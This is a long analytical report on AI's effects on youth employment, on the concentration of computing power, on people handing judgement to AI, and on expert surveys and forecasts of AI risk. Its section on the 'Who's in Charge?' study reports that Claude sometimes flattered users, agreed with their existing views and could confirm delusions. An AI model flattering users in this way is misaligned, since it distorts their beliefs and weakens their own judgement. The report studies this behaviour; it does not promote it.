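The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly have Claude do the task for them. They found no such pattern where users mostly work with Claude or learn from it.

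But the exposed occupations differ from the others in ways unrelated to AI. They boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed group, young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30, so almost half of the fall only reversed the boom. Exposed jobs also employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 points to 9. That adjustment may go too far, because AI could be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

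National data show a much weaker pattern. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, and some young people may have found work at new, small companies that it misses.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

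Many of the jobs that AI can help with are also jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have confused the two. A manager who rarely sees a new employee finds it harder to train and supervise them, which is a reason to hire someone experienced.

Researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations in exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. On their scale of remote work, two standard deviations is roughly the gap between a construction carpenter and a financial analyst. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect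 of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Employers that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors, so the finding doesn't rely only on guesses about which jobs people could do from home. The timing fits too, because the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. A separate study of new workers' pay, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026), found lower earnings in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

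When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect the two teams disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and classified people by seniority, while the payroll records give workers' ages.

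Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work put routine office tasks into a form machines could read, which made them easier to hand to AI. If so, controlling for remote work also removes some of AI's effect. The 19% shortfall accurately describes the firms in the sample, but nobody yet knows how much of it AI caused.

The right response depends on the cause. If it is remote work, managers can learn to train people at a distance or bring beginners into the office more often. If it is AI, employers need fewer beginners, and fewer people will gain the experience that now makes older workers hard to replace.

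### Unemployment and the spread of AI

American unemployment was low in September 2026, at 4.2%, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, a summary of reporting by Fortune. But hiring has been weak. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, and only 29,000 in September. One reason unemployment can stay low despite weak hiring is that fewer people are looking for work. The same report cites an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, under a tougher immigration policy.

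The number of people who quit their jobs may be a better guide to bargaining power, since most people don't quit unless they expect to find something else. The Tribune reports that 3.4 million Americans quit in September, about twice as many as employers dismissed, and that there were 7.5 million vacancies. These figures suggest that employers still need workers.

The Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they use AI, but the answers are a poor guide to how much businesses depend on people. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. If every bakery started using a chatbot, the proportion of firms using AI would rise, but bakers' bargaining power would stay the same. It would be more useful to ask firms how much of their work would continue if half their staff stayed at home.

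### Concentration of spending and computing power

A few companies pay for much of the expansion of AI. McGeever wrote in February that four American technology companies had committed to spend about $650 billion on it in 2026. That is equal to about 13% of annual American corporate profits. Crosby reports that these profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9%, in the second quarter, which implies a total of about $4.9 trillion a year.

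Economists worry about such concentration partly because large companies can turn wealth into political influence. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* describes a small but growing body of research on this link, but says that few studies examine it in the AI industry. It also warns that concentration in that industry might outpace regulators.

Spending figures show who pays for computing power, but not necessarily who controls it. A cloud company may own a data centre and rent all of it to an AI developer for years. The developer then decides which models to train, while the owner may still be able to cut off the power. To measure control, an inspector would have to find out who can start, stop or redirect the work, and these rights are often set out in private contracts.

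Sales are also an incomplete measure of a supplier's power. Two AI suppliers might each earn $1 billion from a government, one by helping officials write letters and the other by running the tax system. If the first withdrew, officials would write their own letters, but losing the second might leave the government unable to collect its revenue. The second supplier could therefore demand far more to stay.

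A company may spend less on lobbying as its influence grows. A company that wants a favourable law has to hire people to argue for it, but if the government depends on it as a supplier, ministers may consult it before they draft the law. A fall in lobbying spending would therefore be weak evidence that AI companies were losing influence.

### Handing judgement to AI

People can also lose influence by letting AI make judgments for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

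Sharma and colleagues consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might ask Claude to make decisions in many parts of their life.

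| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
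| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs was by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought. These cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

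Claude itself classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Even a low error rate can distort a count of rare cases. Claude rated about 1,140 conversations in the sample as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to one harmless conversation in 3,000, about 500 of those ratings would be mistakes. The figures for actual harm, however, are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

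Moderate and severe cases became more common among conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend is less certain than the rates because different kinds of users may have started giving ratings, so it doesn't show that Claude became more harmful. Users also approved of moderate and severe cases more often than average, so a company that trains its AI to win approval may encourage people to hand over their judgement, even if nobody at the company wants that.

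The study covers only a small part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Its definition generally excludes lost skills and its sample excludes business use, so it would miss an official who routinely approves accurate AI recommendations and gradually forgets how to check them. A ministry could look for this directly by recording how often staff overrule AI and occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation to see whether anyone notices.

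### Why the figures may move too late

Labour's share of income and the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI have clearly changed, but labour's share began falling long before modern AI, and the cause of the change in hiring is disputed. Unemployment, resignations and total employment show no general collapse in the need for workers. This is only partly reassuring, because such figures do not always reveal a loss of bargaining power before it has happened.

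A hypothetical company pays 100 call handlers a total of $5 million a year. In the first year, AI becomes able to do their work for $1 million, but the company keeps them until their contracts end after the third year, so their pay and employment don't change until then. A strike would have worked before the first year but would fail at any time afterwards, because the company could immediately switch to AI. If the same thing happened across the economy, workers would lose their leverage two or three years before the labour share fell.

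Wages could even rise in the meantime, as they do at first in the scenario based on Korinek and Suh's simulations. Official figures add further delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated second-quarter productivity growth at 1.4% and later raised the estimate to 2.1%. The American Community Survey data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ended in 2024.

Earlier warnings would require measuring how replaceable people are. Governments could compare the cost of AI with the wages of people doing the same job, or run drills to see how long a port, a tax office or a police force could operate without most of its staff. Both methods would produce false alarms, because employers often keep people they could replace, but they could also give warning while a strike would still work.

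## What expert surveys and forecasts show

Employment figures describe the past, so people planning for AI also ask experts what may come next. A survey published in June 2026 covers dangers that follow a specific pathway as well as slower changes in society.

### Twenty-four risks compared

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team works mainly at the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. The survey used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

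Experts estimated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to address them.

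In this survey, catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold. A 12% chance of catastrophe here therefore does not mean a 12% chance of a million deaths, still less of existential catastrophe.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows five risks whose probabilities fell substantially with mitigation.

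| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigation, bringing the total to five risks. Dangerous capabilities, along with weapons and cyberattacks, are mainly pathway risks. Power centralisation, along with inequality and unemployment, is a change in background conditions. Environmental harm is harder to classify, but the expert quoted on it was worried about data centres' energy use, which a targeted rule could limit. The experts' worries therefore give no reason to abandon either approach.

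Saeri and colleagues think risks like power centralisation persist because of structural causes, such as the advantages of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. They cite Kulveit and colleagues on people's declining leverage, and conclude that safeguards on AI models can't solve these problems. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests competition policy and labour protections.

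But these figures don't show that conditions are harder to change than pathways. Competition is also a background condition, and experts expected mitigation to remove a larger share of its risk than of any other in the table. The share for power centralisation was only slightly smaller than for weapons and cyberattacks. The survey didn't list any "pragmatic" measures, so each expert had to imagine them. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so their results are less useful for choosing what to fund than for identifying which risks to worry about.

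Small differences between the risks mean little, because the 95% range for power centralisation under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which covers the averages for all the other risks in the table. Saeri and colleagues say that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below it.

The figures shouldn't be combined using the formula for independent pathways, which would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe even if every risk had only a 5% chance of causing one. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count as both a weapons risk and a dangerous capability. Saeri and colleagues also warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that they didn't ask about the combined risk.

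### Why the speed of progress matters

Experts' disagreement about how fast AI will improve affects the choice of strategy more than their other disagreements do. Fast progress favours targeted measures, because a company can add a filter within months while tax reform takes years. With slower progress, people have time to build lasting institutions, but employers and governments also have more time to stop relying on people.

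The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) represents the slower view. The institute regularly surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political events. In April and May 2026 it asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, a system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

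The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. It forecasts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, after seeing faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete.

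In its next update, the AI Futures Project added a simple model to illustrate such a forecast. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. He assumed that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months. It would have to grow from 1 (2 minus 1) to 19 (20 minus 1), which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

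The starting figure is uncertain because it combines AI company employees' own estimates with a METR study that found much smaller gains. If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of METR's range, the gain must grow from 0.2 to 19 and the wait becomes 33 months. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

The project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is modestly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured figures that fitted their existing views. One of them, Brendan, thought the model was overconfident and put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%.

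The two forecasts disagree less than the gap between 2028 and 2050 suggests. An automated coder replaces people in one occupation, while AGI as the panel defines it must outperform people in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates don't account for a government slowdown. The panel's dates include any slowdown the respondents expected.

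Even so, the two forecasts have very different implications for a ten-year reform that starts in January 2027. By the panel's estimate, AGI has less than a 25% chance of arriving before the reform is finished. By Kokotajlo's April estimate, AI companies would be able to do without human programmers more than eight years before it is finished, and could use the automated coders to speed up their research.

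The fast view has since become more extreme. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a response to a later AI Futures Project update, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which he presents as lower than the project's own estimate. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or has no fallback for slower progress.

### Faster progress also weakens institutions

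Rapid AI progress makes stabilising measures harder to finish in time, but no less necessary. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to assume that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies among today's ten biggest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about the speed of progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same.

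The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. Faster progress therefore favours targeted measures only to the extent that people can put them in place sooner than broader ones, which isn't always possible. The White House issued its DNA screening policy 15 months later than planned, while a legislature could protect whistleblowers fairly quickly if it wanted to.

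The table can't show how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if an event occurs, from causal forecasts, which estimate the effect of making that event occur. A world with rapid AI progress may also have reckless companies and weak governments. If so, slowing AI without fixing either problem would lower the risk by less than the fivefold difference between the columns.

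### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer surveys about its risks. Of the 826 invited people whose responses Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants put themselves forward. Each person also rated the risks in their own field, where they may be especially worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a rough check on the estimates from Saeri's experts. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel estimated that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies an overall probability of about 16% by that year. Saeri's experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, although most of their thresholds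 for catastrophe were far higher.

Part of this difference arises because Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, gives an example from a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In December 2024, the researchers' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 18.3%, but the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

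The same survey shows how strongly wording affects forecasts of how fast AI will advance. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their equivalent date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and the survey does not establish why they are 56 years apart. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

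Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll by the news site Cybernews that defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 researchers polled, 22.3% said that AGI already existed. Someone using forecasts to plan a reform should therefore ignore the label "AGI" and ask which jobs the system could do, and at what price.

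### A record of underestimating AI

Most forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd found that someone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. His own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

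In April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert on the institute's panel predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that could complete tasks of 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the predicted increase had already happened.

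The same experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from just over three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If task length kept doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April, that would take less than six months.

This is a good reason to plan for faster progress than the median expert expects, but only a weak reason to raise estimates of catastrophe. Someone can underestimate how soon AI will write good software and still overestimate how often people will use it to kill. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes superforecasters' record as persistent over several years of geopolitical questions, but that record evidently didn't carry over to AI capabilities, and nobody knows how well it carries over to AI disasters.

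### Forecasts that are hard to score

METR can check a forecast about software tasks within months, but a single forecast of catastrophe is almost impossible to check. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 12% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the first expert had given that outcome an 88% chance and the second 99%, so the result is only weak evidence that the second estimate was better, and whichever expert was wrong could go on advising governments for decades.

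The survey of 24 risks is easier to check as a whole. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by late 2030 under business as usual, and the other six at least a 5% chance. The expected number that become catastrophic is therefore about two or more, whether or not the risks are correlated. But if they are strongly correlated, the most likely outcome might be none, with a small chance of many, so five years without a catastrophe would not prove the experts wrong.

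People may also never agree on whether a slow change has happened. A million deaths in an epidemic would be fairly easy to recognize, but if elections continued while politicians increasingly deferred to AI, some experts would call it a catastrophe and others would see better government. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social and economic change. Their survey may therefore make pathway risks look worse than the risks of gradual change, especially since it covers only five years.

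Exact forecasting questions help, but they can exclude relevant events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

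If governments began to collect data on gradual disempowerment, such as from staffing drills or counts of how often officials overrule AI, forecasters could predict the results. Anyone could check those forecasts within a few years, though people would still have to judge how much each change mattered.
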